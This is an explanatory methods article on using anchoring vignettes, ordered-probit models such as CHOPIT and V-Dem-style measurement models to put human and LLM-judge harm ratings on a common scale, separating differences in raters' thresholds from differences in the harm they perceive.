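# Anchoring vignettes for putting human and language-model harm ratings on a common scale

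## What a severity rating is and why two raters' numbers may not compare

Anchoring vignettes are short invented cases that every rater in a study grades on the same scale as the study's main material. Survey researchers developed them in the early 2000s to compare answers from people who mean different things by the same answer category. A similar difficulty has since come up in work on artificial intelligence. People grade how harmful a text or a model's answer is, usually on a short scale such as 0 to 3 or 1 to 5, and developers use the grades to train models and check them for safety. Increasingly, the grading is also done by LLM judges, which are large language models (LLMs) prompted to score texts or other models' answers. Some papers, including *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), use "judge" only for a model that grades other models and "rater" for one that grades human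 writing, but the measurement problem is the same. Two raters, human or machine, can give different numbers even when they see the same degree of harm, and matching numbers don't guarantee that they see the same degree.

Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, ran a fairly typical harm-rating task in a graduate course on language processing. Seventeen pairs of students each took 60 prompts (1,020 in total) from a public collection of conversations in which models had produced harmful output. They put each prompt to three small open models (Mistral 7B, MPT 7B and StableLM 7B) and graded the three answers for discriminatory language, offensive content, encouragement of violence or crime, leaks of personal information, and encouragement of bullying or similar behaviour. Harmless answers got 0. Harmful answers got 1, 2 or 3, with 3 for the worst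 and no ties allowed, so the scale is a yes-or-no judgement followed by a ranking. Three larger models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B) then graded the same answers by the same criteria.

The students marked 58% of Mistral's answers as harmful, 61% of MPT's and 49% of StableLM's. The larger models marked fewer. The smallest gap was on MPT, where Sonnet marked 56%. The overlap between rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.53 to 0.60 between the larger models and the students, and 0.70 to 0.79 among the larger models. Atil and colleagues conclude that automated moderation might underestimate harm.

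The percentages fit two explanations. The models may have detected less harm in the answers than the students did, or they may have detected just as much but applied a higher threshold before labelling an answer harmful at all. The first is plausible because the published grading prompt gives the model the three answers without the question behind them, while the students could see the question. Advice to pick a quiet, secluded area reads differently to someone who knows that the user asked how to rob a person in the street.

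The students' own grades have the same problem. Each pair of students had its own 60 prompts, so a pair that gave many zeros may have been lenient or may have had a mild batch. The only check on this is the 85 answer sets, five per pair, that two of the authors also graded.

### From harm to number

A rating can be split into three parts. The first is the harm level of the item being graded, or target item, which is its position on an unobserved continuous scale from harmless to extremely harmful. The second is the harm the rater perceives in the item, which may be more or less than its harm level. The third is the rater's scale use, the set of thresholds the rater applies to turn perceived harm into a number. Each threshold is the amount of perceived harm at which the rating changes from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on. A lenient rater has high thresholds, and so needs to see more harm before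 giving a high number.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, describe safety ratings in nearly these terms, with a true severity, the severity each rater perceives, and a score that depends on the perceived severity. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) summarises a similar, older account from survey psychology by Tourangeau and colleagues, in which a respondent understands the question, recalls what is relevant, forms a judgement and then maps that judgement onto the response scale.

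*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004), the paper that introduced anchoring vignettes, uses age to illustrate thresholds. Suppose a survey asks people whether they are elderly, middle-aged, a young adult or a child, instead of asking for their date of birth. "Elderly" might begin at 40 in a country with low life expectancy and much later in a rich country. A 45-year-old would answer "elderly" in the first country and "middle-aged" in the second, and a researcher with only these answers could easily conclude that the first country had the older population when it actually had the younger one. King and colleagues chose age because people perceive their own age almost without error, so the difference between the two 45-year-olds' answers comes almost entirely from the thresholds.

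Two raters may well perceive the same harm differently, so their ratings can differ even if they use the same thresholds. There is also no independent record of a harm's severity to check the ratings against, as a birth certificate provides for age.

### Why the ratings alone do not settle it

An invented example illustrates the ambiguity. Three raters grade a text whose harm level is 6, where 0 is harmless and larger numbers are worse. Each rater gives a rating from 0 to 3, which is the number of thresholds exceeded by the harm that rater perceives.

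| Rater | Harm perceived in the text | Thresholds | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 2, 5, 8 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 2, 5, 8 | 1 |
| Chloe | 6 | 4, 7, 10 | 1 |

Ben disagrees with Ana about how harmful the text is, while Chloe agrees with her but rates more leniently. If Ben sees every item as two points milder than Ana does, his ratings will match Chloe's on every item, so having them rate more items would not show which of them disagrees with Ana.

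The algebra is short. Write θ for the harm level of an item, *b* for the amount by which a rater sees all items as worse (or, if negative, milder) than their harm level, *e* for random error, and τ for one of the rater's thresholds. The rater passes the threshold when

θ + *b* + *e* > τ, which is the same as θ + *e* > τ − *b*.

The ratings depend only on the difference τ − *b*, so adding two points to all of a rater's thresholds produces exactly the same ratings as subtracting two points from all of the rater's perceptions. King and colleagues make the corresponding point about ordered probit, the standard regression for ordered categories, in which the data cannot determine all the thresholds and the constant term separately.

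Real gaps between ratings are ambiguous in this way too. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, conservative annotators tended to apply the hate-speech label more often than others did. They may have seen more hatred in the posts, or have needed less of it before using the label. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo found that a rater's cultural zone helps to predict safety ratings even after accounting for age, gender and ethnicity. This is solid evidence about ratings, but the coefficient for a cultural zone in their regressions measures a shift in the number given. That shift could be the same whether the zone's members shared a high threshold or saw less harm. The gap between students and models in the Atil study has the same ambiguity.

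Disagreements that cluster at the boundary between two labels do not show that annotators use different thresholds. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators label posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on 67.9% of the offensive posts in the test set and 35.5% of the normal ones, and many of the disputes were only between "offensive" and "hate speech". The paper describes this clustering as consistent with "genuine threshold disagreement". But it is equally consistent with annotators who share a threshold and differ in how much harm they see, because a small difference in perceived harm changes the label only when the post is near the boundary.

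High agreement between raters does not always mean their numbers are comparable, because many agreement statistics measure only whether raters put items in the same order. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve LLM judges score 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. All twelve correlated about equally well with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their overall strictness differed by up to 219 points. The study covers essays rather than harm, but a harm rater could likewise rank items in the same order as other raters and still score them much higher or lower.

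The order of a rater's ratings still carries some information, because thresholds can change how far apart the ratings are but cannot reverse their order. On the robbery question, the students, GPT-4o and Sonnet all ranked the three answers 3, 2, 1, while Llama ranked them 1, 2, 3. Higher thresholds would not produce that difference. Either Llama judged the harm differently or, as the exact reversal suggests, it may have read the ranks the wrong way round.

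Raters can also agree on the order of items but differ in the level of their ratings. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) asked four raters with lived experience of disability to rate 175 prompts for harm from 1 to 5. The raters' medians ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Different thresholds for each number are a natural explanation, but a rater who finds everything somewhat worse would produce the same pattern. Kim and colleagues also report that each rater's highest-rated categories matched that rater's own disability experience, which seems to fit a difference in perceived harm better than a difference in thresholds.

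### What an anchoring vignette is, and what it is not

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a systematic difference between raters or groups in the answers they give for the same underlying level. The term comes from educational testing, where a question has DIF if equally able students have unequal chances of getting it right. In harm rating, DIF occurs when two raters perceive the same harm but one rates it 1 and the other rates it 2 because their thresholds differ.

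An anchoring vignette is a short invented case used to measure differences in raters' thresholds. All raters rate the same vignette, on the same scale as the target items. A vignette for harm might read, "A user complains about a noisy neighbour. A chatbot suggests posting the neighbour's home address online." Suppose Ana rates this 2 and Chloe rates it 1. The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that both see the same harm in the vignette, so the difference in their ratings must come from their thresholds. The second is that each applies the same thresholds to the target items, so the researcher can allow for the difference there.

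*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a set of answers to common questions about the method, describes it as a subtraction. A respondent's answer about himself contains his actual level plus DIF, and his answers to the vignettes contain the DIF, so subtracting the second from the first leaves his actual level. In a survey, that level is a fact about the respondent, such as his health or eyesight, whereas in a harm study it is the harm that the rater perceives in the target item. A correction that works will therefore preserve any real disagreement between Ben and Ana about the text.

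The word "anchor" has several other uses in this field, and they are easy to confuse with this one.

The oldest way to make ratings comparable is to label the points on the scale, for example "not harmful" at 0 and "very harmful" at 3. King and colleagues accept that labels help, though often not enough, because raters can differ over what "very harmful" means just as they differ over "elderly". Raters can also interpret shared written instructions differently. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), Republicans agreed less with Democrats and Independents than those two groups did with each other, although all three rated the same comments under the same guidelines. Labels are meant to make raters' thresholds equal in advance, but they provide no way to measure whether the thresholds are equal.

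A judge's prompt can also include graded examples. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes inserting an already scored answer to anchor the judge's scale, and *Taming Variability* (2025) uses three "few-shot anchors", one low, one middling and one high, to show a judge how to use a range of 0 to 100. These examples come with scores and are meant to change how the judge uses the scale, whereas raters score vignettes themselves, which measures how they use it.

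In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) added a reference answer marked with the top score of 5 to a grading prompt, and GPT-4o changed about 45% of its scores. Some of those changes may be improvements, since a reference answer also shows the judge what a good answer contains. Replacing the digits 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals changed between 16% and 23% of scores, and those changes are harder to defend as improvements.

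Anchoring bias, which is unrelated to anchoring vignettes despite the name, is the pull of a previously seen number on a later estimate. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or at 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 said 25%, and those who saw 65 said 45%. LLM judges show a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told judges that an answer was a revision and showed them a low earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random. Seven of eight models marked the answer down, by as much as 0.7 points on a scale of 0 to 5, though the notice that the answer was a revision may account for part of the drop. Anchoring bias could also affect vignette studies, because a judge that rates a vignette and then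 a target item in the same conversation has just seen a number.

### The question and three answers to it

Many evaluations now use a mixed panel, a set of raters that includes both people and LLM judges. When the people and the models give different numbers, how much of the gap comes from differences in how they use the scale, and can anchoring vignettes remove that part and leave the rest? If differences in scale use go uncorrected, a text's score depends on who graded it. But "correcting" a difference in perceived harm would remove disagreement that may have been the reason for using varied raters.

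One option is to correct the ratings with vignettes, as King and colleagues did for surveys. This is attractive because the researcher writes the cases and can try to make them clear enough that everyone sees the same harm in them.

Others hold that most of the gap is real disagreement and should stay in the data. They can point to patterns that uniform leniency does not explain. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found conservative annotators less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 people in eight countries and found that the ranking of content types by severity varied by country.

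The remaining answer is that raters need calibrating, but not with invented cases. Raters who mostly grade different things can share some real items, called bridging items, that link their scales. Sachdeva and Boudol used 70 social media comments, each with more than 200 human annotations. They fixed each comment's hatefulness at the value estimated from the human ratings, then estimated how lenient or strict nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were by comparison. The models differed systematically from the human raters on this measure. But the estimate of strictness is again the difference τ − *b*, so a model that sees more hatred in every comment and a model with low thresholds would get the same figure.

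## How anchoring vignettes convert ratings to a common scale

Ratings of target items depend only on τ − *b*, the difference between a rater's thresholds and the amount by which that rater sees items as worse than they are. Vignettes add a second set of ratings from the same person or model. This second set is useful under two assumptions, which King and colleagues define.

Vignette equivalence means that all raters perceive the same level in a given vignette, on the same one-dimensional scale, apart from random error unrelated to what kind of rater they are. They may still give the vignette very different numbers, because the assumption is about what they perceive, not how they answer. King and colleagues found a violation while piloting health questions. They had considered describing a person fit enough to run 20 kilometres, but some people in sub-Saharan Africa took a willingness to run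 such a distance as a sign of oddness or even mental illness. They therefore saw the runner as less healthy than someone who could run only 5. Adjusting those people's thresholds would not have helped, because they placed the runner at a different point on the scale.

Response consistency is the assumption that a rater uses the answer categories in the same way for the vignettes as for the subject of the study, which in a survey is usually the respondent. People who feel inferior to the characters in the vignettes might violate it by setting a higher bar for their own "a lot of say in government" than for the characters'. In a harm study, a rater would violate it by being more forgiving towards an invented chatbot than towards a real one. The assumption still allows thresholds to differ between raters, and between questions for the same rater. If someone is lenient about what counts as offensive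 but strict about what counts as dangerous, each of those questions needs its own vignettes.

The algebra shows what each assumption contributes. Let the subscript *t* stand for target items and *v* for vignettes. A rater's target ratings reveal τₜ − *b*ₜ, and the vignette ratings reveal τᵥ − *b*ᵥ. Subtracting the first from the second gives

(τᵥ − *b*ᵥ) − (τₜ − *b*ₜ) = *b*ₜ + (τᵥ − τₜ) − *b*ᵥ.

The goal is to estimate *b*ₜ, the rater's real disagreement about the target items. Response consistency sets τᵥ − τₜ to zero and vignette equivalence sets *b*ᵥ to zero, leaving only *b*ₜ. If either assumption fails, the error biases the estimate of *b*ₜ. For example, if a rater sees the target items and the vignettes as worse by the same amount, *b*ᵥ equals *b*ₜ and the subtraction gives zero. Vignettes can therefore reveal a disagreement about the target items only if it does not extend fully to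 the vignettes.

The correction also covers only differences in how raters use the answer categories, not differences in how they understand the question. For example, a model might interpret "harmful" as illegal, while a person interprets it as hurtful. King and colleagues think ordinary care in writing can prevent such misunderstandings, because their vignettes describe objective behaviour. A harm vignette can describe behaviour just as concretely, but the rater still has to judge how harmful it is.

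### Ranking the target among the vignettes

The simplest correction ignores the size of the numbers and records only where the target falls among the rater's own vignette ratings. Let *y* be the rating of the target and *z*₁ and *z*₂ the ratings of a mild and a serious vignette. The recoded rating, which King and colleagues call *C*, is

- 1 if *y* < *z*₁
- 2 if *y* = *z*₁
- 3 if *z*₁ < *y* < *z*₂
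- 4 if *y* = *z*₂
- 5 if *y* > *z*₂.

Each further vignette adds two values, one for matching it and one for exceeding it, so *J* vignettes give a scale from 1 to 2*J* + 1. Response consistency justifies comparing *y* with *z*₁ and *z*₂ within one rater. Vignette equivalence justifies comparing one rater's *C* with another's, because it means that each vignette represents the same level of harm to every rater. The recoding needs no statistical model and does not assume that the step from 1 to 2 on the rating scale is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

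The method does need raters to put the vignettes in the expected order, and they often don't. King and Wand (2007), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, worked through all thirteen ways to order two vignettes and a target. Their rule is to check every condition in the list above and let *C* run from the lowest value whose condition is true to the highest. When the vignettes are tied or reversed, more than one condition can be true, and *C* becomes a range. The table applies the rule to a scale of 1 to 5.

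| Mild vignette | Serious vignette | Target | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

A tie between the two vignettes does not affect the result when the target lies clearly above or below both. A target that falls between two vignettes rated in reverse order gets a range of 1 to 5, which provides no information.

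*anchors*, Wand, King and Lau's guide to their software for vignette data, gives an example in which 3,500 people rated their own political freedom and that of six invented characters on a five-point scale. Six vignettes cannot all get different ratings on five points, so every respondent had at least one tie. Only 773 respondents used more than one rating and never reversed the expected order. The most common pattern, from 233 people, was the same rating for all six characters. When only four of the vignettes were used, 1,013 people still had a range instead of a single value.

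Some of the reversals came from the order the researchers had chosen for the vignettes. They expected respondents to rate Kay, who publishes criticism of the government in newspapers, as freer than Michael, who speaks his mind although he knows that criticism is frowned upon. About 24% of respondents did so, 32% rated Michael as freer and 44% rated the two equally. After Wand and colleagues swapped that pair and one other, the number of respondents without a reversal rose to 1,246. The ratings themselves had not changed, so the values of *C* depend on the order the researcher chooses as well as on the ratings.

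A researcher who wants to plot the distribution of *C* must choose how to handle the ranges. One option is to drop them, which is safe only if the raters who produce ranges are otherwise like the rest. Another is to split each range evenly, so that a rater with 2 to 4 counts as a third of a person at each of 2, 3 and 4. A regression on the raters' characteristics can instead set unequal shares, based on the values of similar raters who have single values. A worst-case method assigns the ranges so that as many raters as possible share the same value. If the four methods give similar distributions, the ranges don't matter much.

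Short scales cause a further problem, and harm scales tend to be short. On a scale of 0 to 3, a rater who gives the vignettes 1 and 2 has no number left for a text that falls between them, and must give it a 1 or a 2, so *C* will be 2 or 4. A rater who gave the vignettes 0 and 2 could give the same text a 1, for a *C* of 3. With few categories, some of the difference in raters' thresholds therefore remains after the recoding, although King and colleagues describe *C* as free of DIF.

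### Measuring the distance between the vignettes

*C* treats everything between the two vignettes as the same. A formula that King and colleagues give mainly to build intuition uses the distances as well. It supposes that ratings are continuous, that raters perceive without error, and that each rater turns perceived harm into a rating by a straight line. The line has a shift *s* and a stretch *m*, which are that rater's own. If the rater perceives harm μ in the target, and the vignettes have harm levels θ₁ and θ₂, then

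*y* = *s* + *m*μ, *z*₁ = *s* + *m*θ₁ and *z*₂ = *s* + *m*θ₂.

Vignette equivalence appears here as the fact that θ₁ and θ₂ are the same for all raters, and response consistency as the fact that one *s* and one *m* serve in all three equations. The researcher can call the mild vignette's level 0 and the serious one's 1. Then *s* = *z*₁ and *m* = *z*₂ − *z*₁, and the solution is

corrected level = (*y* − *z*₁) / (*z*₂ − *z*₁).

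Suppose two people and an LLM judge each rate the harm of two vignettes and the same target item from 1 to 5. The chatbot suggests posting a noisy neighbour's address online in the serious vignette and leaving an anonymous rude note in the mild one.

| Rater | Mild vignette | Serious vignette | Target | Corrected level | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Person B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 4 |
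| LLM judge | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |

On the raw ratings, the two people agree, and the model rates the target as more harmful than they do. After correction, Person A and the model place the target halfway between the vignettes, while Person B places it level with the serious one. An analyst using only the raw ratings would have reported that the model overrates harm by a point and would have missed the disagreement between the two people.

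The same numbers could also have come from raters for whom the correction is wrong. If the model used the scale exactly as Person A does but judged every case to be one point more harmful, it would still rate the three cases 3, 5 and 4. Its corrected level would still be 0.5, which would hide a real disagreement. Person B, meanwhile, might be one point more forgiving towards invented cases than towards real ones. With the thresholds he uses for real texts, he would have rated the vignettes 2 and 4, and his corrected level would have been 0.5 like the others'. The correction would then have created his apparent disagreement with Person A.

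Even when both assumptions hold, the formula can give wrong results because ratings are whole numbers. For example, Persons A and B might both perceive harm of 0.7 in the target, on the scale where the vignettes sit at 0 and 1. Person A moves from 2 to 3 at 0.4 and from 3 to 4 at 0.9, so she rates the vignettes 2 and 4 and the target 3. Person B moves from 1 to 2 at 0.2, from 2 to 3 at 0.5, and to 4 only at some point above 1, so he rates the vignettes 1 and 3 and the target 3. These are the ratings in the table. The formula treats B's two 3s as equal amounts of harm, although he perceives less harm in the target than in the higher vignette and the two only fall in the same rating category.

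The formula also fails when a rater gives both vignettes the same rating, because the denominator is then zero. If the rater scores the mild vignette above the serious one, the result changes sign. For example, someone who gives the mild vignette 4, the serious one 3 and the target 5, the highest rating on the scale, gets a corrected level of −1 for the target, which is below the mild vignette. A small gap between the vignette ratings magnifies noise. One more point on the target raises the corrected level by 1 for a rater who gave the vignettes 3 and 4, but by only 0.25 for a rater who gave them 1 and 5.

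### Estimating the thresholds

King and colleagues' main proposal treats ratings as categories and perception as noisy. Wand and colleagues call it CHOPIT, for compound hierarchical ordered probit. It consists of one ordered-category regression for the target and another for the vignettes, and the two share their thresholds. King and colleagues wrote it for people rating themselves. With a target text in place of the respondent, rater *i* perceives harm

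*p*ᵢ = μᵢ + *e*ᵢ,

where *e*ᵢ is a random error with a normal distribution and a variance of 1. The term μᵢ is the harm that rater *i* sees in the target on average, which in the earlier notation is θ + *b*. It depends on the rater's characteristics:

μᵢ = *X*ᵢβ + ηᵢ.

*X*ᵢ is a list of observed characteristics (covariates), β holds their effects, and ηᵢ is a random term for whatever the list leaves out. The model can estimate the spread of ηᵢ only if raters answer more than one question about the same thing. The rater gives rating *k* when *p*ᵢ falls between the thresholds τᵢ,ₖ₋₁ and τᵢ,ₖ. The thresholds depend on characteristics too:

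τᵢ,₁ = *V*ᵢγ₁, and τᵢ,ₖ = τᵢ,ₖ₋₁ + exp(*V*ᵢγₖ) for the higher ones.

*V*ᵢ may contain the same characteristics as *X*ᵢ. The exponential is always positive, so each threshold lies above the one before it. A tutorial by the software company Aptech describes a simpler version in which every threshold is a linear function of the characteristics. That version is easier to fit, but its thresholds can cross, which produces negative probabilities.

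For vignette *j*, the rater perceives

*q*ᵢⱼ = θⱼ + *u*ᵢⱼ,

where *u*ᵢⱼ is normal error with variance σ², and turns *q*ᵢⱼ into a rating with the same thresholds. Vignette equivalence is now visible in the notation, because θⱼ has no subscript *i*. Response consistency is the use of one set of γ coefficients in both halves of the model.

If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that rater *i* gives the target rating *k* is

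Φ(τᵢ,ₖ − μᵢ) − Φ(τᵢ,ₖ₋₁ − μᵢ).

The probability of rating *k* for vignette *j* has the same form, with θⱼ in place of μᵢ and both differences divided by σ. The computer searches for the values of β, γ, θ and the variances that maximize the joint probability of all the observed target and vignette ratings.

The model's covariates can separate how much of a rating gap between people and LLMs is disagreement about harm and how much is scale use. Suppose a single characteristic *M*, equal to 1 for an LLM judge and 0 for a person, is included in both *X* and *V*. Its coefficient in β is the difference in perceived harm between LLMs and people. Its coefficient in γ₁ is the difference in their lowest threshold, which also moves all the higher thresholds by the same amount.

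Target ratings alone cannot supply both numbers. Write *c* for the people's lowest threshold, β for *M*'s effect on perceived harm and γ for its effect on the threshold, and leave out the random term. The probability that a rater goes above the lowest category is

Φ(β*M* − *c* − γ*M*) = Φ((β − γ)*M* − *c*).

Only the difference β − γ appears, just as only τ − *b* did before. Suppose that it comes out at −0.4, so that the models give lower ratings than the people. For a vignette, the probability of going above the lowest category is

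Φ((θⱼ − *c* − γ*M*)/σ),

and β does not appear at all, because vignette equivalence has excluded it. If the models also rate the vignettes lower, by an amount that implies γ = 0.4, then β is zero and the whole gap is leniency. If they rate the vignettes just as people do, γ is zero and the whole gap is a difference in perceived harm.

King and colleagues write that without vignettes β and γ would be "dubiously identified", and only from the curvature of the threshold equations. Aptech goes further, saying that β and γ₁ are not separately identified at all for a characteristic that affects both, whatever form the higher thresholds take, because the lowest threshold is linear in the characteristics. The algebra supports Aptech's claim, since the exponential terms describe only the gaps between thresholds and cannot be used to distinguish a shift in all the thresholds from a shift in perceived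 harm.

King and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 2,000 people who rated themselves and 2,000 who rated three vignettes. In one of two invented countries, people's actual levels and their first threshold were both one unit higher than in the other. Ordered probit, which uses no vignettes, found no difference between the countries. CHOPIT recovered both effects with an average error below 0.004. This shows that the vignettes provide the information ordered probit lacks. Because the simulated data met CHOPIT's assumptions exactly, the simulation does not test how well the method works when raters perceive the vignettes differently.

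Because thresholds depend on the covariates *V*, a survey can also save money by showing the vignettes to only a random subsample and estimating the other raters' thresholds from similar raters who saw them. However, the thresholds have no random term, so the model gives two raters with the same *V* identical thresholds. For a mixed panel, a single indicator for "LLM judge" would therefore give all the models one set of thresholds, although LLM judges can differ widely in strictness. Each model, and each person whose individual leniency matters, would need a separate indicator. *V* must also capture enough about the raters that target ratings and vignette ratings are unrelated among raters with the same *V*. This requirement fails if, within such a group, raters who are lenient on the vignettes also tend to be lenient on the target.

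### From rating oneself to rating other things

King and colleagues designed the method for surveys in which each respondent is the only person who rates their own health or freedom. In a harm study, each rater grades many items, and several raters often grade the same item. Political scientists had already encountered this arrangement in expert panels, whose members rate parties or countries instead of themselves.

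In *The European Common Space*, Bakker, Jolly and colleagues used vignettes to compare political parties across Europe. Experts in the 2010 Chapel Hill Expert Survey placed their own country's parties on an eleven-point economic left–right scale. British experts did not place Belgian parties, so the ratings of real parties could not show whether a 4 in Sweden meant the same as a 4 in the United Kingdom. The Atil study had a similar problem, because each pair of students graded its own batch of prompts. The survey added three invented parties, and experts in every country placed them. Bakker and colleagues call these vignettes "bridge votes". The dataset covers 224 experts and 118 parties from 14 countries, and more than 160 of the experts placed the vignettes, which linked the ratings across countries.

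Their method goes back to a model that Aldrich and McKelvey published in 1977 for voters' perceptions of candidates. For expert *r* and party *i*,

*a*ᵣ + *w*ᵣ*y*ᵢᵣ = θᵢ + *e*ᵢᵣ,

where *y*ᵢᵣ is the placement the expert reports, θᵢ the party's true position, and *a*ᵣ and *w*ᵣ the shift and stretch that convert this expert's numbers to the common scale. The formula for two vignettes is a special case without error, in which *w*ᵣ is 1/(*z*₂ − *z*₁) and *a*ᵣ is −*z*₁/(*z*₂ − *z*₁). For Person A that gives *w* = 0.5 and *a* = −1, so her rating of 3 becomes −1 + 1.5, or 0.5 again.

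Bakker and colleagues' technique assumes a form of response consistency, although they describe it as resting on vignette equivalence alone. It gives each expert one shift and one stretch, which apply to both the invented parties and the real ones. Using expert panels does remove one threat to response consistency. Experts rate parties rather than themselves, so they have no reason to hold themselves to a different standard from the characters in the vignettes. The same is true of human harm raters, but not of an LLM judge that grades its own answers.

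The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) works with categories instead of straight lines. V-Dem, which has its institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate countries year by year on matters such as freedom from political killings, usually with about five experts per country and a scale of 0 to 4 for that question. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, set out the project's statistical model. In the notation used here, with a text as the item, rater *r* perceives item *i* as

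θᵢ + *e*ᵢᵣ,

where the errors are normal with standard deviation σᵣ. The rater gives rating *k* when this perception lies above the threshold τᵣ,ₖ₋₁ and no higher than τᵣ,ₖ. So the probability of rating *k* is

Φ((τᵣ,ₖ − θᵢ)/σᵣ) − Φ((τᵣ,ₖ₋₁ − θᵢ)/σᵣ).

Each rater has individual thresholds, which no longer have to follow from a list of characteristics, and an individual σᵣ, which measures reliability. A rater with a small σᵣ makes small errors, so the model gives that rater's perceptions more weight when estimating the item's level. A rater with a very large σᵣ produces little more than noise. Separating thresholds from reliability matters for LLM judges because a reliably strict judge and an erratic one need different treatment, and an average of their ratings doesn't show which is which.

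In these equations, a vignette is one more value of *i*, and it differs from a real country and year mainly in that many more experts rate it. The model estimates its level along with all the others. Pemstein and colleagues give it a starting estimate based on the level its writers intended, with the vignettes for each question spaced evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, but the ratings can move that estimate. A real comment that everyone rated would link the raters in much the same way, so choosing between vignettes and bridging items means choosing which cases to use, not a different statistical method.

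Individual thresholds take a lot of data to estimate, and many V-Dem experts rate only one country. The model's starting assumption is therefore that an expert's thresholds lie near the average for that expert's country, and each country's average near the world average. Enough ratings can move an expert's estimated thresholds away from the average, but with few ratings the estimates stay close to it. Pemstein and colleagues admit that their figure for how far thresholds normally stray from the average is somewhat arbitrary, and that it reflects an assumption that differences in scale use are not especially large. A harm study could pool people with people and models with models in the same way. There would be less reason to assume that the two groups' averages lie close together, and a study that assumed this anyway would underestimate the difference in scale use between people and models.

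A more serious difficulty with using the V-Dem model to study disagreement is that its θᵢ has no subscript for the rater, for target items as well as vignettes. The model therefore assumes that all raters see the same harm in every item, apart from random error. If Ben sees every text as two points milder than Ana does, the model would treat him as a lenient rater, and the results would not show his disagreement. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model largely assumes there are no systematic differences between raters beyond those covered by varying thresholds. This is reasonable for V-Dem, which aims to produce one best estimate of how free a country was from political killings. CHOPIT and the two simpler corrections keep a separate harm level for each rater or type of rater, so they can show that people and models disagree.

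A mixed panel can combine the two by adding one term to the V-Dem equation. Let *T*ᵢ be 1 for a target item and 0 for a vignette, and let *b* be the extra harm that models see in the target items compared with people. A model's perception is then

θᵢ + *bT*ᵢ + *e*ᵢᵣ,

and a person's is the same without *b*. The vignettes fix the thresholds, since *b* plays no part in them, and *b* comes from the target ratings that remain unexplained. It corresponds to the coefficient on *M* in CHOPIT. A single *b* captures only a uniform difference, so a panel that disagreed about insults and agreed about threats would need a separate *b* for each kind of content.

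### Whose zero and whose unit

Ratings cannot determine the common scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every harm level and threshold leaves the differences between them, and so the probabilities, unchanged. Doubling everything, including the standard deviations of the errors, leaves the ratios inside Φ unchanged as well. The researcher therefore has to fix the zero point and unit by convention before estimating the model.

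The software of Wand and colleagues offers two conventions for setting the scale's zero and unit. By default, it follows ordinary ordered probit, leaving out the constant in μ and setting the error variance to 1. The alternative sets the lowest vignette to 0 and the highest to 1, as in the three-rater example. V-Dem's scores centre roughly on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Sachdeva and Boudol took the scale for their bridging comments from human ratings, but for comparison they also fitted a scale to the LLM ratings alone, without using human ratings to fix it.

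Under this convention, a level of 0 in the three-rater example is the harm of suggesting a rude note, not the absence of harm. A milder text would therefore get a negative number, and a level of 1.0 is not twice as harmful as 0.5. The levels also depend on which vignettes the researcher chooses. If the researcher replaced the serious vignette with a worse one, and Person A rated it 5, her corrected level for the same target would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. Under the two assumptions, raters' corrected levels would still be comparable, because they would all change in the same way.

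Developers usually need a rating on the original scale, so they have to choose whose scale to use. V-Dem uses average thresholds to translate its estimates back into the categories that a typical expert would choose. In the three-rater example, Person A's scale runs from 2 at the mild vignette to 4 at the serious one. Converted to that scale, Person A's rating of the target is 3, Person B's is 4 and the model's is 3. On the model's scale, which runs from 3 to 5, the same three judgements are 4, 5 and 4. A rule that blocks anything rated 4 or higher would block the text only under Person B's judgement if it used Person A's scale, but under any of the three judgements if it used the model's.

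## Survey and expert-panel evidence for correcting ratings

A striking argument for vignettes comes from a survey in which correcting the ratings reversed the result. In 2002 King and colleagues surveyed 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. They asked how much say respondents had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, with five answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Before correction, the Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents. This is hard to believe, because Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in an election that observers declared free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China.

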